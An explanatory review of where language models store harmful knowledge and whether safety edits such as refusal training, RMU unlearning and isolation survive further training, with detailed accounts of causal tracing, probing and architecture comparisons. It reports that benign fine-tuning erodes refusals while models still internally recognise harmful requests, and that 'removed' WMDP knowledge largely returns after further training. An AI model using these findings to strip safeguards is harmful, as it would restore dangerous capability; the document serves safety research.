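# Where language models store harmful knowledge, and whether safety edits last in different architectures

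## What are harmful knowledge and safety edits, and how do model architectures differ?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. It also learns facts and procedures, some of which could materially help someone cause serious harm, for instance with a dangerous virus or an attack on a power grid. Researchers call this harmful (or hazardous) knowledge. This knowledge is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A safety edit is any change a developer makes to those weights to remove, overwrite or isolate harmful knowledge, or to make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests.

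Research on safety edits covers localisation and persistence. Localisation is the search for the layers, components or directions that a piece of knowledge depends on, in the hope that an edit can target them. Persistence is how much of an edit's effect remains after further training. Either could vary with a model's architecture, which is how its parts are connected. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* that the early findings about where models store facts came from a single family of models, GPT-style transformers.

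### Knowing, recognising, refusing

Suppose someone asks a chat model how to culture a pathogen. The weights may or may not contain the answer, the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing the request) may or may not differ from those for a harmless request, and the model may answer or decline. Any of these can change without the others changing, although people often treat them as one property called "safety".

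*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that a model can retain knowledge it has been trained to refuse to share, using geography as a harmless stand-in. The experimenters trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse certain geography questions, and to name a plausible wrong place if an attacker removed the refusal. When given several candidate answers, the trained copies picked the correct one 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model. The copies therefore kept almost all of their geographical knowledge, though they would seem ignorant in open conversation.

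Further training can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even though its activations still distinguish them from harmless ones. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property from activations) to each of eight chat models to detect whether a request was harmful. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to 138 versions of these models that had been further trained on benign data. In 84 of the versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with had risen by ten percentage points or more. At the last token of the request (a token is a word or piece of a word), the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.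 Slightly later, at the last token before the answer begins, the readings for harmful requests had shifted toward the harmless side.

A probe shows only what information the activations carry, and Cao and colleagues note that the model need not use it. Still, a refusal rate alone is a poor guide to what happens inside the model. It doesn't distinguish a model that no longer detects harm from one that detects it and answers anyway, or measure how good the answer would be.

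### Four kinds of safety edit

The most common safety edit is refusal training, in which developers train the model on examples or ratings that favour declining harmful requests. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, describe it as shallow because it changes the model's behaviour but leaves the harmful knowledge encoded, where anyone who gets past the refusal can reach it.

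Fact editing changes one association at a time, so that the model gives a new answer instead of the old one. It is hard to decide which related facts an edit should also change. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) uses the example of Paris being the capital of France. Should a model that has lost this fact also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the French capital? Editing one sentence does not settle that question, and harmful knowledge can rarely be stated in a single sentence.

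Unlearning aims to remove a whole domain of knowledge from a finished model. For example, developers might train the model to lose expert virology while keeping the rest of biology. RMU, a widely used method, pushes the model's activations on hazardous text toward a random direction. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues for unlearning over refusal because an attacker who tricks a model into cooperating gains little if the model has no dangerous knowledge to give.

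Unlearning may not achieve that, and Yoon and colleagues object even to the name. In the strict sense, they argue, a developer starts with a training set *D* and a precisely listed subset *F* to forget, and succeeds if the resulting model is statistically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on *D* without *F*. Developers doing safety work almost never have such a list or comparison model. They start from a policy about what the model should not do, and test for wrong answers. Yoon and colleagues would call methods like RMU "obfuscation". The distinction matters in practice because if an edit has only made knowledge hard to extract, further training may make it easy to extract again, which researchers call relearning.

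The remaining approach, isolation, arranges training so that harmful knowledge collects in designated parameters, which the developer can then delete. The usual tool is gradient masking, which lets chosen training data update only chosen parameters. According to Jin and colleagues, earlier isolation methods required training a model from scratch, because they keep the knowledge out of the other parameters while the model first learns it. Jin and colleagues instead try to move the knowledge within an existing model. Isolation is attractive because one training run can produce both a full model for vetted researchers and a cut-down one for the public.

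(Filtering the training text beforehand is a close relative, but it is not an edit, since the aim is that the model never learns the material.)

### Open weights and further training

Whether safety edits last matters more because many developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, instead of keeping their models on their own servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the control a developer gives up by releasing such a model. Users can switch off any filter that sits outside the model and train the model further on whatever they like. Nobody can monitor use centrally or recall the copies. When outside evaluators found problems in an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading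 more than three million times a month.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists ordinary fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets among the accident risks, because it can unintentionally weaken safety training. Once the weights are public, developers therefore have to rely on safeguards built into the weights themselves.

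Open-weight models are not far behind the best proprietary models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a benchmark score that a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

Casper and colleagues also state that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. A developer can realistically hope to make this require a lot of both. Persistence is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on the amount and kind of training the edit has to withstand.

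Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model, usually on a much smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs fewer computing resources. It freezes each original weight matrix *W* and learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to *W*, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner width (the "rank") of 16, *B* and *A* together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

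LoRA's small size does not make it harmless to safety training, though full fine-tuning did more damage where Cao and colleagues compared the two. Llama-3.1-8B, which originally complied with 0.7% of their harmful requests, complied with 34–59% after LoRA on three benign instruction datasets and with 54–84% after full fine-tuning on the same three. (The learning rates differed, so this compares two recipes and not two amounts of freedom in the weights.)

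### Measuring what remains

Researchers usually use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, to test whether a model still has harmful knowledge. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, lists 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Because publishing questions about weapons would be dangerous, Li and colleagues asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous material. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

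Every WMDP question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%, and a model whose harmful knowledge has been successfully removed should score close to that. On the biology questions, random guessing would score within about 2.5 percentage points of 25% in 95% of runs, so a difference between 24% and 26% is noise. Researchers normally report a general test as well, often MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, because a model that has forgotten everything would also score about 25% on WMDP.

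Li and colleagues take a low WMDP score to mean that a model likely lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use. They are more cautious about high scores, since a model may have the relevant knowledge but be unable to combine it into a working sequence of steps. Their claim about low scores now looks weaker than their claim about high ones, because Yoon and colleagues classify WMDP as a test of suppressed capability, and a model may still have the knowledge it suppresses.

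Further training is one way to find out, and it needs a number of its own. Jin and colleagues use the kept share:

kept share = (score before removal − score after further training) ÷ (score before removal − score right after removal)

If a model scores 80 before removal, 30 right after it, and 60 after further training, the removal lowered the score by 50 points and the training restored 30 of them. The other 20 points are still missing, so the kept share is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. Correcting the scores for lucky guesses would rescale the numerator and denominator equally, so the share would not change.

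On the biology part of WMDP, the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 83.2% originally and 44.1% after RMU. Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, and its score rose to 78.3%. The kept share, meaning the fraction of the original drop that remained, is 4.9 ÷ 39.1, or about 13%. They had removed the life-science subsets from that data, so new biology training is unlikely to explain the recovery. Most of the knowledge that RMU had apparently removed must have still been in the model in some form.

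The kept share can also make a weak edit look good, so it means little without the final score. In the same experiments, an unlearning method named NPO lowered the score only from 83.2% to 76.4%, and further training left it at 76.0%. Its kept share was therefore 106%, even though the model still answered about three quarters of the questions correctly.

### Inside a transformer layer

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same internal plan. For each token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. In the notation of Choe and colleagues, the state *h* of a token after layer *l* is

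*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ

or in words: new state = old state + attention output + MLP output. (The equation leaves out some rescaling steps.)

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over the earlier tokens and adds a weighted mix of their information, so the last position in "the capital of France is" can use information from "France". The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, then processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. A common interpretation is that the first matrix detects patterns and the second adds the information associated with them, which is why people describe MLPs as a store of facts.

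Each layer only adds to a token's state. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore write the state at any layer as the token's starting vector plus everything that attention and MLPs have contributed up to that point. A model with 40 layers has 80 contributions, one from attention and one from the MLP in each layer. Researchers can restore or delete one of them and see how the answer changes, as they do in causal tracing. Deleting one also alters those that follow, because each layer takes the earlier contributions as input.

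### What other architectures change

A mixture of experts (MoE) keeps attention as it is and splits the MLP into many smaller ones, called experts. In each layer, a small component called the router scores all the experts for the current token, picks the *K* with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers and uses eight per token, along with a shared expert that runs every time. The router learns how to divide tokens among the experts, so a subject such as virology won't necessarily have its own expert. But a developer can delete a whole expert. Every token uses the attention weights, the embeddings (the starting vectors for tokens) and the shared expert, and Jin and colleagues found that some harmful knowledge stays behind in parameters like these.

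A state-space model (SSM), such as the well-known Mamba, does not use attention. It carries information along the text in a recurrent state of fixed size. At each token, it reduces part of the old state, adds new information, and computes its output from the updated state. In Mamba, the current token determines how much to keep and how much to add. A transformer can look back at any earlier token directly, while an SSM can use only what remains in its state. The original Mamba design keeps the residual stream but combines token mixing and per-token processing in a single block, so there is no exact equivalent to asking whether a fact is stored in attention or in the MLP.

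Hybrid models typically place a few attention layers among many recurrent ones. Jamba, from AI21 Labs, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, so these categories overlap.

The models described so far write from left to right, one token at a time. A masked diffusion model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, beginning with the tokens it is most confident about. It usually contains an ordinary transformer, so the layer equation still holds, but attention runs in both directions and every layer runs again in each round. Cao and colleagues saw the reading of harm change as refusal weakened at the moment just before the answer begins, and a masked diffusion model has no single moment like that.

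## How do researchers find where a model stores something?

To locate a fact in a model, researchers run the model on text, measure or change its activations, and infer which components the fact depends on. They have to infer this because nobody can read a fact directly off the weights. GPT-2 XL, the model in many of the experiments below, consists of 1.5 billion unlabeled numbers. Researchers use several methods, which measure different things and sometimes give conflicting results.

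### The MLP as a memory

The search began with MLPs, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a typical transformer layer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that an MLP works much like a lookup table. Leaving out a constant term, its output for a token vector *x* is

MLP(*x*) = Σᵢ *f*(*x* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

Each *k*ᵢ, or key, comes from the MLP's first matrix, and the matching value *v*ᵢ comes from its second. The dot product *x* · *k*ᵢ is large when the token vector resembles the key, and *f* turns negative matches into zero. The layer then adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys matched strongly. Each key-value pair is one neuron. (Attention also has "keys" and "values", but they are unrelated.)

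To see whether the keys detect anything recognisable, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They collected the 25 training fragments that best matched each key, and graduate students looked for patterns in the fragments, finding at least one for every key. In the lower layers, the fragments often shared a last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

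The values had some connection to the next word. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word was the one that followed its key's best-matching fragment in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing.

These experiments don't suggest that each fact has a separate location, though, because a layer's output combined contributions from hundreds of neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked next word was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron in it.

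### Knowledge neurons and gradient attribution

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts. They used BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks, and gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Their method, gradient attribution, relies on the gradient, which measures how much the probability of the right answer would change if a neuron's activation changed slightly. Because the effect can level off as the activation grows, they raised each neuron from zero to its normal activation *w̄* in 20 steps and combined the gradients:

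score = *w̄* × ∫₀¹ (∂*P*(α*w̄*) / ∂*w*) dα

*P* is the probability of the right answer, and α runs from 0 to 1. As written, the formula equals *P*(*w̄*) − *P*(0), which is how much the answer's probability would fall if this neuron alone were set to zero. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly on most of several differently worded prompts for the same fact, to exclude neurons that respond only to the wording.

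This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active made almost no difference.

Both results are somewhat weaker than they look. Dai and colleagues adjusted their selection threshold until the average number of neurons fell between two and five, so the figure of about four neurons per fact partly reflects that choice. The score also favours neurons whose removal lowers the answer's probability, so removing them would be expected to lower it. A test on new text from the web is more independent. With the answer masked, the neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on passages that mentioned both halves of a fact (such as Ireland and Dublin), compared with 0.019 on passages chosen only for mentioning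 the first half.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same procedure to grammar. In BERT they found one neuron shared by the singular words "this" and "that" and another shared by the plural words "these" and "those". Suppressing such neurons shifted the probabilities but had little effect on which word was most likely. A 29% fall can likewise leave an answer unchanged, since it would lower a probability of 90% only to 64%. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. That conclusion depends partly on how "knowledge" is defined, but their results show that the method is not specific to facts.

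A high score therefore shows only that a neuron helps produce a particular answer to particular prompts. The neuron may not contain the fact, and other neurons may contain it too. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) describes earlier work that found separate groups of neurons, each able to express the same fact independently. If a model has two such groups, removing either one may change very little, and both could receive low scores.

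### Causal tracing, step by step

Causal tracing tests whole layers at particular positions in the text. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran each prompt through the model three times. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the steps are:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The experimenters save every activation and note the probability of "Seattle".
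2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle". The model loses information about which building the prompt mentions, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but overwrite one activation, at one token and one layer, with its saved clean value. The rest of the computation continues from there.

They then compare the probabilities of the right answer:

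total effect = *P*(clean) − *P*(corrupted)

indirect effect = *P*(restored) − *P*(corrupted)

In an invented example, "Seattle" has a probability of 65% in the clean run and 5% in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 60 percentage points. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of "Space Needle" raises the probability to 35%, an indirect effect of 30 points, or half the total. Restoring the same layer at the word "in" raises it to only 6%, an indirect effect of one point. Researchers repeat this for every token and layer and plot the results as a map.

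The indirect effects on such a map don't have to add up to the total effect. If restoring layer 16 instead of layer 15 gave 37%, the two indirect effects would be 32 and 30 points, which sum to 62, more than the total of 60. Much of what layer 16 contains came from layer 15, so the two restorations largely recover the same information.

Meng and colleagues averaged the results for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and found an average total effect of 18.6 points. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention outputs recovered 1.6. Another peak appeared in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer there. They proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about the subject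 when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

A large indirect effect shows that a state carries information that helps restore the answer, but not that the fact is stored there. If the subject is a single token, for example, restoring its embedding removes all the noise and fully recovers the answer, even though the embedding may hold little more than the word's identity. A state in a higher layer could also be passing on the subject's name, which later layers use to retrieve the fact.

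### Severing and knockout

Researchers use severing to test which route the restored information takes. They restore a clean state in a low layer as before, but freeze that token's MLP outputs at their values from the corrupted run. The restored information can reach the answer only by routes that avoid those MLPs. In the invented example, suppose restoring layer 5 normally raises the probability of "Seattle" from 5% to 29%, but only to 9% with the MLPs frozen. About 20 of the 24 recovered percentage points then depended on the MLPs.

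When Meng and colleagues severed the MLPs by freezing them, restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring higher layers kept most of its effect. Freezing attention produced no similar pattern. This is better evidence for the role of MLPs than the restoration map alone, because it shows that information about the subject has to pass through them, but they could be transforming that information without containing the whole fact. A small effect also doesn't rule a component out. Choe and colleagues found that restoration and severing gave conflicting results for early attention layers in Qwen models, and concluded that severing had not suppressed attention enough.

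They therefore used knockout, which removes a component's output from an otherwise normal run. They zeroed the outputs of either attention or the MLP in five consecutive layers at the subject's last token, then counted how many of the 50 highest-ranked output tokens still resembled words associated with the subject in Wikipedia.

Knockout tests whether a component is necessary, while restoration comes closer to testing whether it is sufficient. Barez and colleagues write that the sets of components researchers identify are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. A knockout may have no effect because another component has taken over, or a large effect because it has damaged the model in general. GPT-2's first MLP, for example, strongly affects the output whatever the task, so removing it would disrupt the recall of almost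 any fact. Researchers therefore need to check whether a knockout also disrupts unrelated facts before they link the component to the fact they are studying.

Testing components in groups can help when some components act as backups for others. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) searches for a small set of components to intervene on together, and treats ordinary causal tracing as the case where the set has one component.

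### Activation patching and the choice of comparison

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. The runs can come from different models if their activations are compatible. Causal tracing is one version, in which the run that receives the activation has been damaged with noise. Another version uses a similar subject instead of noise. For example, researchers can copy activations from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the output changes from Rome to Paris, the copied activations carried information that distinguishes the two buildings.

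The choice between noise and replacement can considerably change where a model appears to store a fact. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16. With replacement, that peak barely stood out. The highest value under noise was two to five times the highest under replacement. They tentatively suggest that this is because noisy embeddings are unlike anything in the model's training and disrupt its normal workings. They do not dismiss results obtained with noise, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak.

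Replacement is also narrower because it only detects information that differs between the two runs. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous European landmarks. A component that carries only that information has much the same content in both runs, so copying it changes little even if the model relies on it.

The choice of score also affects the results. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a wrong one, because probabilities can hide components that push against the right answer. They also found a more pronounced peak when they restored several neighbouring MLP layers together than when they restored each layer separately and added up the effects.

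Studies of other architectures also differ in these choices. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses the logit difference between a correct and an incorrect answer, such as "Virginia" and "Milan" for the location of a road in Virginia. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead reports the share of lost performance that a restoration recovers, because the size of the loss varies widely between models. A taller peak in one architecture therefore means little unless the experimenters corrupted the input and scored the result the same way in both.

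### Linear probes

Unlike the methods above, a linear probe leaves the activations unchanged. It multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight and uses the sum to predict a property. Researchers train it on labelled examples and test it on new ones.

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained probes to identify the relation a sentence described, such as parent and child. The probes used readings taken just before the model named the second person or thing in the relation. Attention consists of several parallel units called heads, and the probes did best when they received each head's contribution separately. With five possible relations and five training examples of each, they reached 90–91% accuracy in four models, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the probes received only what the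 heads had drawn from the last token in the name of the first person or thing, so much of the readable information about the relation came from elsewhere in the text.

Popovič and Färber could also calculate which heads and words a probe relied on, but they stress that this explains the probe's decision, not the model's computation. A successful probe shows that information can be read from the activations, but the model may not use it. The fine-tuned chat models, for example, complied with requests that their activations still marked as harmful. Barez and colleagues add that a failed probe doesn't prove the information is absent, since the model may encode it in a form the probe can't read.

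Some researchers recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and then testing them by intervention. In amnesic probing, for instance, researchers remove the information that a probe found and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Counts of which experts a mixture-of-experts router selects for a subject also need this kind of test, because frequent use alone does not show that an expert is necessary.

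### Does the answer change with the wording?

If a fact has a fixed location, causal tracing should find it however the prompt is phrased. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 XL with a tool for exploring edits, and recorded the layer that tracing identified for each wording.

| Prompt | Answer | Traced layer |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
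| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | Seattle | 14 |

This is a case study with a handful of prompts, and the prompts are not perfect paraphrases. Benz and colleagues report similar variation for other facts, but say it needs more thorough investigation. The traces tended to fall in the same broad region, but the three Eiffel Tower results still span nine of the model's 48 layers, which is a problem for anyone who wants to edit just one layer. The variation is compatible with Meng and colleagues' peak at layer 15, because an average over 1,000 facts can have a clear peak even if individual prompts peak at different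 layers.

Some knowledge may have no stable region. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) traced how models answer direct questions about the date and found no consistent layer or token position across types of prompt.

### What "located" can mean

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "located" for three different findings, none of which guarantees the others. It can mean that researchers can read the information from a component's activations, that intervening on the component changes the model's answer, or that changing the component's weights changes what the model has learned.

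The Space Needle prompts show that reading a model's intermediate states and intervening on them can point to different layers. When Benz and colleagues converted the states into word scores, "Seattle" was already among the top ten words at layer 3 for the first wording and layer 2 for the second. Causal tracing pointed to layers 18 and 14, respectively. "Seattle" probably appeared early because the model associates it with "downtown", since the effect vanished in the third wording, where "downtown" no longer came just before the answer. Someone relying only on the word scores might have looked for the fact more than ten layers too low. Testing whether causal tracing finds good layers to edit requires experiments that change the weights.

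Removing harmful knowledge is more demanding than any of these tests, because components other than the one a researcher finds may hold the same information or supply it when the question changes. The tracing experiments also use facts with a clear subject and a short answer, often a single token, whereas instructions for culturing a pathogen have many steps and no single word whose probability represents the whole procedure. A researcher can trace one fact within the instructions, such as the name of a reagent, but that would not locate the model's ability to put the steps together.

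## Does the place where facts are stored change with the architecture?

The early evidence that middle-layer MLPs recall facts at the end of the subject's name came from GPT-2 XL. If other architectures recall facts elsewhere, an edit designed for GPT-style models could miss its target. Researchers have since repeated the tracing experiments on newer transformer families, Mamba, masked diffusion models and mixtures of experts. All of these studies traced harmless facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, rather than knowledge of pathogens or cyberattacks. Applying their results to harmful knowledge means assuming that models store it in a similar way.

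### Qwen against GPT and LLaMA

Choe and colleagues compared 17 transformers: five GPT models, three LLaMA models, five Qwen2.5 models and four DeepSeek models. The DeepSeek models are LLaMA and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of a larger model (distillation). For each model, the researchers took 100 facts that it completed correctly and ran restoration, severing and knockout tests at the last token of the subject.

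In most of the GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP outputs brought back the most probability. In the Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, much of which came from the fourth layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Similarly, in the knockout tests, zeroing early MLPs sharply reduced the number of subject-related words among the top outputs of the GPT and LLaMA models, and zeroing early attention did the same in most Qwen models. Choe and colleagues concluded that Qwen models concentrate factual recall in early attention layers.

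Their severing test doesn't support this. They severed the attention layer and the MLP layer where the effect was most concentrated, one at a time, and measured how much of the restoration effect disappeared.

| Model | Drop after severing the MLP | Drop after severing attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | about 0% |

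Choe and colleagues say the conflict arises because information blocked at one attention layer may reach the same place by another route, while information blocked at an MLP cannot. They therefore trust knockout more than severing.

That explanation is plausible, but it should also apply to GPT-2 XL, where severing attention removed almost four times as much of the effect as in Qwen. Qwen, like the other three models, depends mainly on MLPs in this test. A layer that the model can bypass so easily is also unlikely to hold the only copy of a fact.

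Knockout has a different weakness, because without early attention the last token of a name can't receive information about the tokens before it. "Needle" would never be combined with "Space", so the model would fail to recognise the Space Needle no matter where it stored the building's city. To test whether multi-token subjects explain Qwen's reliance on attention, Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration test on 100 prompts they wrote with single-token subjects. The early attention effect was still stronger in the Qwen models than in GPT-2 XL. Multi-token names therefore don't explain the restoration result, though they could still explain part of the knockout result.

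Even with a one-token name, the restored attention output may only be passing on the subject's identity, since a token also attends to itself.

Choe and colleagues also asked whether some design choice could account for the difference between families. They compared the following features, among others.

| Model | MLP width | Attention heads, all layers | Vocabulary | Where recall concentrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
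| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 1,200 | 50,257 | Early MLPs |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 8,192 | 512 | 128,256 | Early MLPs |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 14,336 | 1,024 | 128,256 | Early MLPs |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8,960 | 336 | 151,936 | Early attention |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13,824 | 1,920 | 152,064 | Early attention |

Neither MLP width nor the number of heads separates the two groups. The type of attention doesn't either, because the LLaMA and Qwen models both use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their weights. Vocabulary size does separate them, but Choe and colleagues consider LLaMA's vocabulary too close to Qwen's for size alone to be the cause. With so few model families, any difference between the companies' training procedures would separate the groups just as well. Choe and colleagues found no single cause and suspect a combination of design and training.

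The family pattern also has exceptions. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the knockout test indicated a role for early attention, as in Qwen, although the restoration test had shown no clear attention effect. GPT-2 Large showed an early attention effect in the restoration test. The distilled models mostly resembled the models they came from. The one based on LLaMA-8B relied on early MLPs, and the one based on Qwen-14B relied on both early attention and early MLPs, but the one based on Qwen-7B gave inconsistent results. The resemblance suggests that a model acquires its pattern during its original training and that distillation doesn't usually change it.

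Two other groups have traced Qwen2.5-7B. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) reports that, over 1,000 prompts, attention's contribution peaked within the first five layers and then quickly diminished, and that both attention and MLPs were essential. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found that early MLPs were the main site in the instruction-tuned version of the model, and that early attention had a secondary effect. That study restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, and Zhang and Nanda found that restoring layers together makes MLP peaks more pronounced. The number of layers restored together may therefore affect which component appears to be the main site.

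In all three studies, early attention contributes to factual recall in Qwen2.5 models. The evidence that attention, rather than the MLPs, stores the facts is much weaker. In Choe and colleagues' own larger set of restoration results, both components contribute in the Qwen family. Someone editing a Qwen model would therefore have good reason to test the attention layers as well as the MLPs.

### Mamba

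Mamba differs from GPT-2 far more than Qwen does, since it has neither attention nor separate MLPs. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. Each Mamba layer adds a single output *o* to the residual stream:

*o* = *W*ₒ(*s* ⊗ *g*)

The vector *s* comes from the recurrent path and carries information from earlier tokens. The gate *g* comes from the current token's own vector. The model multiplies the two entry by entry (⊗), so the gate controls how much of each entry in *s* gets through. The matrix *W*ₒ then converts the product into the layer's output.

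The experimenters used activation patching with a replaced subject. They copied states one at a time from a run on "Michael Jordan professionally played" into a run on the same prompt about Pelé, and measured how far the probability of "basketball" recovered. On average across 400 facts, copying had a strong effect at the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the late layers. Meng and colleagues had found the same two places in GPT-2 XL.

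Individual components matched less closely. Copying *s* had a strong effect only at the end of the prompt, much like attention in GPT models. No component behaved like a GPT MLP, which has a strong effect at the subject and little at the end. The gate came closest, but its effect was very weak.

When Sen Sharma and colleagues severed the paths one by one, severing *o* did the most damage at the subject's last token, which they took as a sign that *W*ₒ is important. But this result was to be expected, because severing *o* also cuts off *s* and *g*. Their editing experiments are more informative. They made small changes to one matrix at a time so that the model would give a new answer about a subject, and tested this on 2,000 facts. Changes to *W*ₒ in the early and middle layers worked best overall, although changes to the matrices that feed *s* and *g* also succeeded in many layers. Mamba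 therefore seems to recall facts at a similar position and depth to a transformer, but with less specialised components.

The two models also resembled each other in how they got from the subject to the answer. For some relations, a linear formula estimated from five examples can approximate the model's remaining computation. The formula reproduced the model's correct answer for more than half of the facts in 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia.

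To trace how information moves between tokens, the experimenters took 700 facts and blocked what individual tokens passed on, replacing a token's input to the recurrent path with an average value in ten neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the subject, which specify the relation, lowered the probability of the answer by up to 50% in the early-to-middle layers. Blocking the subject lowered it in two places: the early layers, where the model has to combine the parts of a name, and layers 43 to 48, where it apparently passes information about the subject to later tokens. The test is cruder than the transformer version, in which researchers can cut the connection between two chosen tokens, because in Mamba every later token loses the blocked information, including those between the subject and the end of the prompt.

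Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the shared location comes from the task, not the architecture. A model that processes text from left to right can't identify the Eiffel Tower until it reaches "Tower", and only then can it use the facts it has stored about the building. They expect other left-to-right architectures to recall facts at the same point. One Mamba model and one transformer are weak evidence for such a general claim, but it could be tested on models that can process text in both directions.

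### Masked diffusion models

In a masked diffusion model, every token of a name can draw on the other tokens and on the rest of the sentence, so the model could recognise the subject before the name's last position. If recall happens at that position in other models because they read left to right, there is no obvious reason to expect it there in a diffusion model.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared two diffusion models with left-to-right models of about the same size and depth: LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, so it can't have inherited the place where it stores facts from a left-to-right model. Dream's developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5, so that pair shows what changes when a left-to-right model becomes a diffusion model.

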